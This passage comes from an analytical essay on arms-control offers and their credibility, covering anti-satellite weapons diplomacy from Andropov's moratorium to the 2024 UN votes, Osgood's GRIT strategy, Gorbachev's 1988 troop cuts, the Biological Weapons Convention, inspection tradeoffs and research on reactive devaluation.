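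These objections are strong against a ban on owning anti-satellite weapons but weaker against a ban on testing them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) urged the administration to accept a mutual halt to tests against objects in space, arguing that this would hold back homing sensors, the most critical and least developed part of the technology. *Space weapons*, a 1984 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, treated the 1983 Soviet draft as a workable starting point, since Moscow would presumably accept its own text. The administration could have proposed keeping the parts it could verify and dropping the clause on manned spacecraft. Instead, Reagan told Congress in March 1984 that formal negotiations would not be productive until his officials had found practical solutions (Reagan 1984).

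### Andropov's moratorium

Andropov also promised the senators an immediate moratorium. Under the Soviet wording, which Issraelyan (1983) circulated in Geneva in *Letter Dated 25 August 1983 Addressed to the Chairman of the Committee*, the Soviet Union would not be the first to put any type of anti-satellite weapon into outer space as long as other countries also refrained.

The senators saw that the moratorium required little of Moscow. In *Dangerous Stalemate*, Pell, Long and colleagues (1983) wrote that the Soviet Union had already tested its interceptor and might see little need for more launches, whereas the American missile had not yet been tested. They were sceptical of the moratorium but took the draft treaty seriously, because only negotiation would show whether Moscow wanted a ban and would accept strict verification. A news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive,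 recorded that other observers linked the pledge to Reagan's missile defence plans. Podvig found that the moratorium and the 1983 draft were not a direct response to those plans. They continued earlier Soviet efforts and owed something to a campaign by scientists in several countries.

The moratorium became more of a burden with time. On 13 September 1985 an American missile launched from an F-15 hit a satellite for the first time, which gave Moscow an excuse to resume testing. The official Novosti press agency had threatened that such a test would end the moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Make a 'Star Wars' Threat of Own*, but Moscow did not resume. At the end of the decade the moratorium was still hindering engineers who wanted to modernise the old interceptor. The Foreign Ministry tried several times to cancel the upgrade to strengthen the Soviet position in the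 talks, but the defence industry saved it.

Soviet restraint also had more effect in Washington than its small initial burden on Moscow would suggest. Late in 1985 Congress barred further American tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union refrained from such tests. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1986), the White House complained that Congress was obstructing the only programme that could soon offset a Soviet monopoly.

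The Soviet Union continued to develop weapons that the moratorium did not cover. In November 1984, two weeks after the second American flight test, it approved an anti-satellite missile for its MiG-31 fighter. In November 1990 it flew a new interceptor, Naryad-V, into space and back without completing an orbit. Whether that flight broke Andropov's promise depends on whether a weapon that only passes through space counts as having been put there. Russia and China later addressed that question in a treaty they drafted.

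### The Russian and Chinese draft treaty

On 12 February 2008 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, presented a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament on behalf of Russia and China. Its parties would place no weapons in outer space and would neither use nor threaten force against objects there. The draft defined a space weapon as a device placed in space and specially produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt objects in space, in the air or on the ground. A device counted as "placed" if it circled the Earth at least once, followed part of an orbit before leaving it, or stayed permanently in space.

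Thirteen months earlier, China had destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile launched from the ground, creating more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. The missile never entered orbit, so under the draft China could have kept it and built more. China could also have repeated the test, because the draft banned hostile acts against space objects, and shooting down your own satellite is not a hostile act. The revised draft of June 2014 made this clearer by defining force as intentional damage to objects under another state's control.

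Both versions left verification to a possible later protocol. Russia and China had suggested in 2006 that it might be better to agree on the treaty first, because verifying a ban on space weapons would be so difficult and expensive.

The United States replied in August 2008 and again in September 2014. It objected that nobody could verify the ban, and that the draft left out ground-based anti-satellite weapons, the most pressing threat to satellites. It also pointed out that a party could legally develop space weapons and store them on the ground, ready for a quick breakout.

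Russia and China answered in 2009 and 2015 that the ban on force would already make it illegal to attack a satellite from the ground. They argued that banning the missiles themselves would be impractical because missile defence interceptors and some ballistic missiles can also reach satellites. They added that governments still value the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons from orbit, even though it has no verification system either.

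The point about missiles is sound, and Adelman had made it himself about the interceptors around Moscow. It explains why the draft let countries keep their missiles, but not why it let them go on destroying satellites in tests. Those tests are easy to verify, because radars on several continents can detect a satellite breaking up. Russia and China instead proposed to ban weapons in orbit, which are far harder to identify, since a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also ram it.

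The draft's scope also matched their interests. China had just shown that it could destroy a satellite from the ground. The United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and was free for the first time in 30 years to put missile defences in orbit. The draft would have banned them again.

The American objections were accurate, but they do not fully explain Washington's opposition. President George W. Bush's 2006 national space policy opposed any new legal limits on American access to space or use of it, so a better verification clause would not have won Washington's agreement in 2008. President Obama's 2010 policy allowed the United States to consider space arms control that was fair, verifiable and good for national security. Russia and China could therefore have tested the American position by adding a ban on destructive tests to their revised draft in 2014, but they did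 not.

### The American pledge of 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own dead satellites with a ground-launched missile. The strike created more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and the seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russians, had to shelter in their spacecraft. On 18 April 2022 Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests, and she invited other countries to make the same promise.

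The pledge left the United States free to keep and improve every missile able to reach a satellite, and to fire one past a target without hitting it. The country could also develop jammers, lasers and manoeuvring satellites. The pledge covered only tests, not use in war.

The United States could also give up destructive tests and lose very little, because it did not need another one. On 20 February 2008, eight days after Lavrov presented the draft treaty, an American warship had used a modified missile defence interceptor to destroy a failing American spy satellite. Washington said it acted to protect people on the ground from the satellite's toxic fuel. Whatever the motive, the shot showed that an interceptor already in service could reach a satellite in low orbit.

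Russian and Chinese diplomats likewise complained that Washington had finished the tests it needed and now wanted to stop others from testing, and that the pledge did not limit the development, production, deployment or use of the weapons. They saw the pledge as a distraction from their own treaty. Their criticism resembles Eisenhower's complaint about the Soviet halt to nuclear tests in 1958, but it is awkward coming from Russia and China because they had also finished successful tests, so the pledge would have burdened them little more than it burdened the United States.

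On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and India, which had destroyed one of its own satellites in 2019, abstained. At least 37 states have since made the pledge, including every member of the European Union. Most of them have no missile that can destroy a satellite, so they gave up nothing. Russia, China and India, the other three countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles from the ground, have not joined.

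The best argument for the pledge holds whether or not the United States was sincere. Debris can threaten any country's satellites, and in higher orbits it can remain dangerous for decades, so each test that a country forgoes helps everyone with something in orbit. The United States operates more satellites than anyone else and so gains most from clean orbits, which gives it a lasting reason to comply. Harris also attached no condition to the promise, whereas Andropov's moratorium and the Soviet halt of 1958 were both set to lapse if a rival carried on. Other countries would also know if the United States broke its promise, because they would see the debris.

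### Two votes on weapons in orbit

In February 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon to destroy other satellites. President Putin denied that Russia intended to put nuclear weapons in space. The United States and Japan then drafted a Security Council resolution that affirmed the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and urged states not to develop weapons designed to be placed there.

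Before the vote on 24 April, Russia and China proposed an amendment that would have extended the appeal to weapons of every kind in space. It needed 9 votes to pass and received 7, with 7 against and one abstention. The Council then voted 13 to 1 for the original text, with China abstaining, but Russia cast the one vote against and so vetoed it. On 20 May Russia put forward its own resolution against all weapons in space, which also failed by 7 to 7 with one abstention.

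| Text | For | Against | Abstained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian and Chinese amendment, 24 April | 7 | 7 | 1 | Too few votes |
| American and Japanese resolution, 24 April | 13 | 1 | 1 | Russian veto |
| Russian resolution, 20 May | 7 | 7 | 1 | Too few votes |

Each side accused the other of insincerity. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, asked what Russia was hiding if it would not reaffirm a rule it claimed to follow. Her Russian counterpart, Vasily Nebenzya, called the resolution a cynical ploy and said Washington wanted to keep its freedom to deploy other weapons in space. In May the American delegate replied that the Russian text was meant to distract from the veto. He also accused Russia of launching a probable anti-satellite weapon four days earlier, into the same orbit as an American government satellite.

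The choice of scope explains much of the quarrel, because each government supported the text that restrained its rival. The narrow text would not have restricted the United States, which was not planning to put nuclear weapons in orbit, but it would have restricted Russia heavily if the accusation against it was true. The wide text would have restricted American options for missile defence.

The veto is still more informative than the failed Russian resolution. A country with no such programme would have lost little by supporting a resolution that 13 members backed and even China did not oppose. The appeal not to develop these weapons went beyond the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids only placing them in orbit, but Moscow had accepted such a limit before. *ASAT Arms Control* describes how the SALT II treaty, which the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but which never entered into force, would have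 banned developing and testing systems for putting nuclear weapons into orbit. The veto is a reason to take the American accusation more seriously, though it does not prove that the satellite exists, since Russia may simply have refused to let Washington choose the scope.

### Interceptors in orbit

The United States is now developing the kind of weapon that Russia and China wanted to ban. On 27 January 2025 President Trump ordered the armed forces to plan a national missile shield, later named Golden Dome, with large numbers of interceptors in orbit to hit missiles soon after launch. In a joint statement that May, Russia and China condemned the plan for orbital interceptors and again called for a treaty based on their draft. The US Space Force awarded the first prototype contracts in November.

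The draft therefore burdens the United States much more than it did in 2008, although its definition of a weapon has hardly changed. It bans devices placed in space to destroy objects in flight, and each orbital interceptor would be such a device. American officials describe the interceptors as defensive, but an interceptor that can hit an accelerating missile could probably also hit a satellite.

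Russia also now has more to give up under a ban on space weapons. FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) reports that Golden Dome has spurred Russian investment in nuclear-armed weapons that could threaten large groups of satellites, including commercial ones. It describes Russian development and testing of nuclear-armed satellites and improved orbital bombardment systems. Golden Dome cannot have started this work, because Washington publicly accused Russia of it almost a year before Trump's order, but it may well have brought the programme more money and support. If the account is right, Russia is campaigning for a ban on all weapons in space while developing one that the Outer Space Treaty already forbids it to deploy.

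A Russian government that expected to lose a race in orbit could want the ban while still preparing for its failure, much as Soviet industry worked on Skif while Gromyko's drafts were before the United Nations. After Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986, Soviet leaders seem to have paid more attention to how such programmes affected their position in the arms talks, as Podvig describes. A state commission removed the experiments that might have looked like weapon tests from a version of Skif due for launch in May 1987. Moscow has shown no comparable restraint since 2024.

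### Testing the scope

Nearly every proposer says it left out some items because nobody could verify them. A negotiator can test that claim by comparing the missing items with the included ones. The claim is plausible if the missing items are harder to check, but if they are easier, the proposer had some other reason. The negotiator can then offer to add the missing item that is easiest to check and see whether the proposer accepts.

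| Proposal | Missing item | Could others check it? | What the proposer did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet draft, 1981 | Ground-launched interceptors | Tests yes, stockpiles hardly | Added them in 1983 |
| Russian and Chinese draft, 2008 | Destructive tests from the ground | Yes, from debris | Voted against such a halt in 2022 |
| American pledge, 2022 | The missiles themselves | Hardly | Kept them |
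| American pledge, 2022 | Destructive tests by orbiting interceptors | Yes, from debris | Has not added them |

The Soviet Union does better in this comparison than its critics at the time would have expected, because it widened its ban to cover its own working weapon. The offer would have been stronger if it had admitted having that weapon. The Russian and Chinese draft does badly because it left out a halt to tests, and its sponsors rejected one when other states offered it separately. They could have voted for the halt and still pressed for their treaty, even if a halt alone would have left American plans for orbit untouched.

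The difficulty of verification explains most of the American pledge's limits, but not all of them. Inspectors cannot easily tell anti-satellite missiles from missile defences, so it is reasonable that the pledge does not ban the missiles themselves. But verification does not require limiting the pledge to "direct-ascent" tests, and destroying a satellite with an orbiting interceptor would leave the same kind of debris as hitting it from the ground. If the United States offered to drop the term, it would take on little extra burden and remove a fair Russian and Chinese objection.

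The United States has also been inconsistent about verification. It rejected the wider ban on space weapons partly because nobody could verify compliance, yet in 2024 it asked states not to develop nuclear weapons for orbit, a commitment at least as hard to verify from outside. It could answer that it was reinforcing an existing treaty and that a nuclear explosion in orbit would be far more destructive. That is a reasonable defence, but in making it the United States would concede that a ban can be worth having without reliable verification, as Russia and China had argued.

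A ban's scope can be narrow both because that suits the proposer and because others couldn't verify a wider ban, as with the exemption for underground nuclear tests in 1963. If monitoring later improves, a proposer limited only by verification should be willing to widen the ban, while one that wanted the exemption will look for a new reason to keep it. The same check applies to definitions, such as China's narrow one for autonomous weapons, when the limits of verification don't explain what the definition leaves out.

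## Actions that made cheap offers believable

If nobody believes an offer, the proposer can start restraining itself before its rival agrees to anything, so that the rival can judge an action as well as a promise.

### Osgood's plan

In the early 1960s Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, turned this idea into a strategy called GRIT, short for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. One side would take a conciliatory step, invite a response, and take a bigger step if the rival responded. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reported a talk in which he found hope in the arms race because it had accustomed the great powers to responding to each other's moves.

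Osgood's 1962 book, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), sets out rules under which the proposer announces each step before taking it, presents it as part of a deliberate policy and openly invites the rival to reciprocate. The proposer takes larger risks only as the rival responds. It mixes arms measures with cultural, economic and legal ones, and it continues for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing or a crisis breaks out elsewhere. *An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* (1961) blamed the failure of earlier Soviet and American gestures on the lack of such rules. Neither government had announced its gestures in advance, explained what response it wanted or followed them up.

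The hardest part of the plan is choosing the size of the steps. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains that each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the proposer, yet large enough to convince the rival that something has changed. But an insincere government can also take a small, reversible step at little risk.

Osgood's rule about persistence partly solves this problem. In the trial game described earlier, an insincere side expected to gain 0.6 by faking restraint, so it would give up 0.1 on one small step. If its rival withheld trust until the insincere side had taken seven such steps, that side would give up 0.7, more than it expected to gain. If the rival trusted it after only three steps, it would lose 0.3 and still come out ahead by faking.

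Even a long run of small steps may reveal little about how a government will behave when more is at stake. The arms control scholar Sarah Bidgood cites this objection from a colleague, Wheeler, and notes that Osgood's later version of the plan did more to protect a proposer from a rival who took advantage. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, argued that the Cold War was more about national interests than wills. He also doubted that workers in arms factories would support a policy that threatened their jobs. If he was right about interests in a given dispute, the two sides would be in Deadlock, and a conciliatory step would give the rival something for nothing.

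### GRIT in the laboratory

Svenn Lindskold and other psychologists tested the plan with repeated games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one experiment, 96 people played against a partner whose moves the experimenters controlled. The partner cooperated half the time for the first ten rounds. It then either continued as before or announced a conciliatory policy and followed it, with some retaliation. In the last ten rounds it always cooperated.

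Participants chose before, at the same time as, or after the partner. Those who chose after could exploit a cooperative move without risk, much as a government can exploit a rival's unilateral step. The results supported the prediction that the announced policy would draw more cooperation, even from this group.

Another experiment gave 120 people six levels of cooperation to choose from. It compared GRIT with a version that added tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other side's last move. Adding tit-for-tat brought no advantage, which suggests that a proposer that has announced its policy and is following it need not match its rival move for move.

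However, the experimenters had programmed the partner to keep its word. Their tests therefore support the claim that a sincere player can win cooperation by announcing its steps and persisting. Unlike the players in Yoder and Haynes's experiment, the participants did not risk meeting a partner who was being conciliatory in order to cheat later.

### The exchange of 1963

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained too. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech the two governments agreed on a hotline. The test ban treaty followed that summer, and the two sides also made reciprocal cuts in military budgets, in the production of nuclear material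 for weapons and in troops in Central Europe.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this exchange "the Kennedy experiment" and treated it as a trial of conciliatory steps. In his account, it stalled by the autumn because it was working too well. Public hopes were high, West Germany was objecting, and an American election was approaching. The Soviet Union had also begun offering its own steps, which the United States had to reciprocate or lose the goodwill the exchange had created.

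Kennedy probably wasn't following a plan. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said he did not hear of GRIT until the 1980s and that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind after the speech. According to the Belfer Center's article, Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Bidgood found it listed in Kennedy's papers, but one entry describes a copy sent in by a man in Michigan, which doesn't prove that Kennedy read it. The same article criticizes Etzioni for leaving out the steps that continued under President Johnson, so the exchange may have slowed without ending.

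The early steps were easy. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn, and neither side closed off any of its later options. The steps probably worked because both governments already wanted calmer relations after the Cuban missile crisis, and each needed only a modest sign that the other did too. The United States was reluctant to continue once the Soviet Union asked for more, which fits Wheeler's objection.

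### Gorbachev's cuts of December 1988

Gorbachev (1988), in *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*, announced on 7 December that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, whatever happened in talks with NATO. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them by 1991. A total of 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks would leave those countries, including units trained for assault landings and river crossings. The divisions that stayed would lose many of their tanks and become "unambiguously defensive". Gorbachev called the cuts "an invitation to work together", according to a news report in Papers Past, which was in the spirit of Osgood's rules.

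The size of Gorbachev's announced troop cut was weak evidence of sincerity. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that the Soviet Union had about 5.1 million people under arms and a shrinking pool of recruits. After the cut it would still have more than twice as many people under arms as the United States, and it might cut construction brigades rather than combat-ready soldiers.

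The details were more persuasive. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* reported that only 10% of the Soviet troops in the three countries would leave, but more than 40% of the tank divisions in the region. An army attacking across Central Europe needs massed tanks to break through, and special units to cross rivers and seize ground behind the front. A defending army needs far fewer of both. The cuts therefore took little from a Soviet government that wanted only to defend itself, but would have deprived one planning a surprise attack of the forces it most needed.

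The cuts also gave NATO more warning of an attack. American intelligence expected that the Soviet Union could still attack deep into Western Europe, but only after a general mobilisation, which would be hard to hide. As in the trust model, earlier warning meant that NATO needed less trust to hold back.

### How Western governments changed their estimates

Two weeks before Gorbachev's speech, American intelligence agencies had predicted that Moscow would prefer to trade cuts with NATO. They thought it might make unilateral gestures, such as withdrawing troops from Hungary, or pass off a reorganisation as a reduction. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA analyst, was testifying to a Senate committee while Gorbachev spoke. In that testimony, also released by the National Security Archive (2018), a research group, he said that if his office had predicted a week earlier that Moscow would cut 500,000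 troops, "we would have been told we were crazy".

By March 1989 the agencies had changed their view. The CIA's *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine* (1989) reported "a dramatic alteration in our forecast" and concluded that 25 years of growth in the Soviet ground forces had ended. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency dissented, arguing that the continuity in Soviet policy mattered as much as the changes.

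Analysts could check much of this from outside. The National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989) compared the promises with what the United States had observed by 1 September, a third of the way from the speech to the end of 1990 by the strictest reckoning and nearly half by the council's own:

| Item | Promised cut | Observed by September 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Tank divisions in Eastern Europe | 6 | 3 |
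| Tanks in Eastern Europe | 5,300 | up to 2,800 |
| Tanks west of the Urals, including Eastern Europe | 10,000 | 1,600 |
| Artillery west of the Urals | 8,500 | 1,400 |
| Combat aircraft west of the Urals | 800 | 530 |

The 1,600 figure is lower than the one above it because most of the tanks that left Eastern Europe had gone to other Soviet units. In January Marshal Akhromeyev had said the army would destroy all 5,000 tanks it withdrew. By May the chief of the General Staff was reserving the right to keep them, and the army was using them to replace older models at home. Much of the withdrawn divisions' artillery had probably stayed in East Germany to strengthen the divisions that remained.

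The council still concluded that the withdrawal was real and would greatly reduce the Soviet ability to attack. That was a fair judgement, because tanks stored beyond the Urals could not take part in a surprise attack on West Germany, although keeping them made it easier for the Soviet Union to rebuild its forces later.

Political leaders moved more slowly than the analysts. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the incoming President Bush, later described the speech as "a largely rhetorical flourish" and opposed an early summit. Bush wanted time to review American policy, and he and Gorbachev did not meet again for a year. The National Security Archive regards the delay as a lost opportunity for much deeper cuts. Some allies worried about maintaining military spending. On the day of the speech, Italy's defence minister complained to an American envoy that a sense of diminished threat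 was "infecting" parliaments and making this hard to do.

### Economic need as a rival explanation

The CIA thought Gorbachev was cutting his forces mainly to rescue the Soviet economy. American agencies put Soviet military spending at 15–17% of national output, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says*. Gorbachev told his colleagues in November 1988 that the country spent more than twice as much on its military as the United States did. Although he was making real cuts, he refused to publish the figures because he feared they would discredit his whole foreign policy.

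American analysts disagreed about what this need implied. Some saw the new policy as a search for "breathing space" and expected Moscow to return to its old behaviour once the economy recovered. Others saw a lasting change in how Soviet leaders understood their interests. Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* favours the second view. He argues that Western leaders came to trust Moscow more because of a series of costly signals: the cuts, the 1987 missile treaty, and the Soviet decision in 1989 to let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall.

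Economic need explains why Gorbachev wanted smaller forces, but not why he cut tanks and river-crossing units. A government that wanted to save money and keep the option of attacking would have begun with construction troops or the garrisons facing China. It would also have tried to trade the withdrawal from Eastern Europe for cuts by NATO, as American intelligence had expected. Economic need may explain why he didn't wait for a deal, since talks could have taken years and his officials were already preparing the economic plan for 1991–95. He also hoped that NATO would spend less if it felt safer. The choice of what to cut therefore supports Kydd's argument better than the fact that the cuts were unilateral.

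The two explanations are compatible, but they differ over how long Moscow would keep wanting smaller forces. The 1988 cuts could not settle that question. Soviet restraint in 1989 was stronger evidence, because Moscow gave up an alliance that would have been very hard to recover. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 with its economy still in crisis, so nobody found out how a richer Soviet government would have behaved.

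Bush had the same mixture of motives for his own unilateral cuts. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow had raised fears about control of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, he announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) reports that he also wanted to save money and was ready to act without a Soviet response. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar cuts, which one Soviet official expected to save about 11 billion roubles.

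Some of Gorbachev's advisers doubted the American offer at first. Bush had sent a diplomat to explain it and then telephoned Gorbachev before going on television, whereas Gorbachev had sent a letter about his 1985 test moratorium and then announced it publicly. Bidgood and Revill recommend such private notice to make a rival less likely to dismiss a step as propaganda. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2025) warns that a rival may also mistake a poorly explained step for weakness. Good communication probably helped in 1991, but Bush and Gorbachev also trusted each other by then, and both countries had finished modernising their nuclear forces.

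### Two signatures on the biological weapons ban

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered plans to dispose of the American stock. The decision involved little military sacrifice. His science advisers had reported that such weapons acted slowly, kept badly in storage and were unpredictable on the battlefield, and the National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great". Tests had shown that a large biological attack could work, but the United States kept its nuclear and chemical weapons, which were ample substitutes.

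Nixon does not seem to have renounced biological weapons out of moral conviction. He was privately dismissive of the treaty that followed, and he left the decision out of his memoirs. The United States was also facing criticism for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and it worried that poorer countries might acquire biological weapons. Because renouncing them served its own interests, it had little reason to cheat. Starting in July 1971, it destroyed its stocks and converted its plants to other work, with wide publicity, and it later invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted site.

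The Soviet government had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971, after Nixon's announcement, it accepted a separate biological treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts that August and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention had no inspections. A party that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

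The Soviet Union then expanded its secret programme. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that developed biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 it had existed.

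Both governments had signed the same text, and signing required little of either. The United States had little to lose by complying, which was a reason to expect that it would. The Soviet Union would have lost a programme it valued if it had complied, so its burden was low only if it cheated. Without inspectors, it could sign and keep the programme, risking only exposure.

The destruction of American stocks was the most visible difference between the United States and the Soviet Union, but it did not prove American sincerity. A government could destroy one stockpile in public and hide another, and a government that had never owned such weapons would have had nothing to destroy. Bidgood and Revill cite a Russian scholar's later view that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever Washington did to prove them. Telling the two signatories apart with much confidence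 would have required access to laboratories and factories, which both had left out of the treaty.

### What inspection gives away

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) explains why governments that would both gain from a ban may still fail to agree on inspection. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating in time. But the more they see, the more the other side learns about where the host's forces are and how weak they may be, which it could use to attack or demand concessions. A ban is possible only if some level of inspection can assure one side without putting the other at too much risk.

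Suppose inspectors must visit 12 sites a year to catch a violation in time. If the host can open 20 sites before its rival learns enough to threaten it, the two can agree on any number from 12 to 20. If it can safely open only 8, they cannot agree, even if both are sincere. New monitoring technology might reduce the number of sites inspectors need to visit, and moving secret work away from the sites might let the host safely open more of them.

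One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed United Nations inspectors for years, and many foreign officials concluded that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons. But it had destroyed most of its stocks in 1991, and the Americans who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no active stockpiles. Saddam had reason to fear what inspectors might learn, because American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on his security services. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed some of those services' buildings.

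A government that refuses an inspection may be hiding a violation, a weakness or an unrelated secret. Suppose a government seems equally likely to be cheating or honest. If 90% of cheating governments and 60% of honest ones would refuse a broad inspection, a refusal raises the estimated chance of cheating from 50% to only 60%. If a narrower inspection would be refused by only 10% of honest governments but still by 90% of cheating ones, a refusal raises the estimate to 90%.

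An inspection narrowed to protect a host's secrets must still be able to find violations, or cheats will accept it too. Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention tries to meet both needs by letting the host cover unrelated equipment. The seismometers that American scientists placed near Semipalatinsk in 1986 came closer to meeting them, because they could detect nuclear explosions and revealed little else.

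## How judges of an offer go wrong

People judge an offer partly by who makes it. In 1986 the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger and their colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for the two superpowers to halve their long-range nuclear weapons at once and gradually eliminate the rest by early in the next century. The researchers told some people that the plan came from President Reagan, others that it came from a group of policy analysts, and the rest that it came from Mikhail Gorbachev. They then counted how many in each group thought it would favour the United States or treat both sides evenly.

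| Author named in the survey | Thought the plan even or favourable to the United States |
|---|---|
| Reagan | 90% |
| Policy analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

People rated the plan almost as highly when it was attributed to analysts as when it was attributed to Reagan, so Gorbachev's name lowered its rating much more than Reagan's name raised it. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) discusses this tendency to value a proposal less because a rival made it. The percentages are better known than the study that produced them. In an earlier article, Ross listed the full report as still under review at a journal.

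The plan was actually Gorbachev's. He proposed "nuclear disarmament by the year 2000" on 15 January 1986, as von Hippel (2026) recalls in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*. Many American officials treated it as pure propaganda, but documents released by the National Security Archive show that Reagan, whose name won the plan the most support in the survey, welcomed Gorbachev's proposal.

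### The same plan under another name

Ross's group found a similar effect at Stanford, where students were pressing the university to sell its investments in South Africa. Students rated the university's compromise plan more highly when it was only a possibility than after the university announced it. The plan was the university's both times, so dislike of the university cannot be the whole explanation. Students may have lost interest in what they could already have, or suspected that the university picked the plan that burdened it least.

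*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three later experiments on a conflict in which the participants had far more at stake. In the first, Israeli Jews read a peace plan that their own government had written, and those who thought it was Palestinian rated it lower. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish hawks also thought a plan from a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people and good for the Palestinians, although Jewish doves did not. A judge can therefore discount a proposal from a political opponent at home much as they would one from a foreign rival.

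Other evidence limits how far these results extend. In spring 2006, interviewers telephoned 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, a peace plan that unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations had negotiated. They asked people to imagine polls showing that most Israelis, or most Palestinians, supported or opposed the plan. When people imagined that most Israelis supported it, 57% said they would vote for it, compared with 39% when they imagined that most Israelis opposed it. Imagining Palestinian support made no measurable difference.

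People were more willing to vote for the plan when both publics leaned the same way, even if both leaned against it (55% compared with 46%). This difference could be due to chance, but they seem to have thought that a deal only one public favored would collapse. The survey does not refute the earlier experiments, because supporting a plan is different from writing it, and because the imaginary polls changed people's beliefs about Palestinian opinion by only about half a point on a seven-point scale.

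### When the author is evidence

Rating a plan lower because a rival proposed it can be sensible. Suppose half of all plans with terms like these would be fair and half would give the rival an advantage. If the rival would propose 30% of the fair ones and 60% of the one-sided ones, a plan it proposes has a one-in-three chance of being fair. If the judge's own government would propose 60% of the fair ones and 10% of the one-sided ones, its plan has a six-in-seven chance. Someone who knows little about missiles would therefore be right to rate the two plans very differently.

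The gap in the 1986 survey does not by itself prove bias. Simple distrust of Soviet promises can't explain it either, because the Soviet Union would have had to keep the same promises whoever wrote the plan. Respondents must have thought that Gorbachev's authorship revealed something about the terms, or else reacted to his name without much reasoning. We can't tell which from the survey, because it did not measure how much each person should have inferred from the name.

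Bias is easier to recognise when a judge counts the same evidence twice. A judge may read a vague clause in its worst sense because a rival wrote it, and then mark down the whole plan for the same reason. In the example above, counting the rival's authorship once lowers the chance that the plan is fair from one in two to one in three, and counting it twice lowers the chance to one in five. The third study by Maoz and colleagues examined how much different readings of a plan's terms contribute to devaluation.

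Experts reading precise terms should rely less than pedestrians do on knowing who wrote the proposal, because they can work out for themselves how much it would burden each side. If changing the author's name still changes their estimate of that burden, bias becomes the more likely explanation. They can still reasonably use the name to predict what the author will do after signing.

### Dulles and Soviet bad faith

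Some judges discount a rival's actions so heavily that nothing it does can restore trust. In *The belief system and national images* (1962), the political scientist Ole Holsti looked for this pattern in the public statements of John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959. Holsti started from the idea that leaders act on their image of another state, and that this image may be inaccurate.

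Holsti tracked how hostile, strong and successful Dulles considered the Soviet Union, and his overall opinion of it. When Dulles saw less hostility, he also saw more weakness and failure, while his overall opinion stayed about equally bad. He took Soviet firmness as proof of hostility, and Soviet concessions as proof that Moscow was too weak to act on that hostility. In May 1956, after the Soviet Union announced it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles told reporters he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

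A judge who reasons like this assumes that an insincere rival is as likely as a sincere one to make any given concession, so no concession, however large, can raise the judge's trust.

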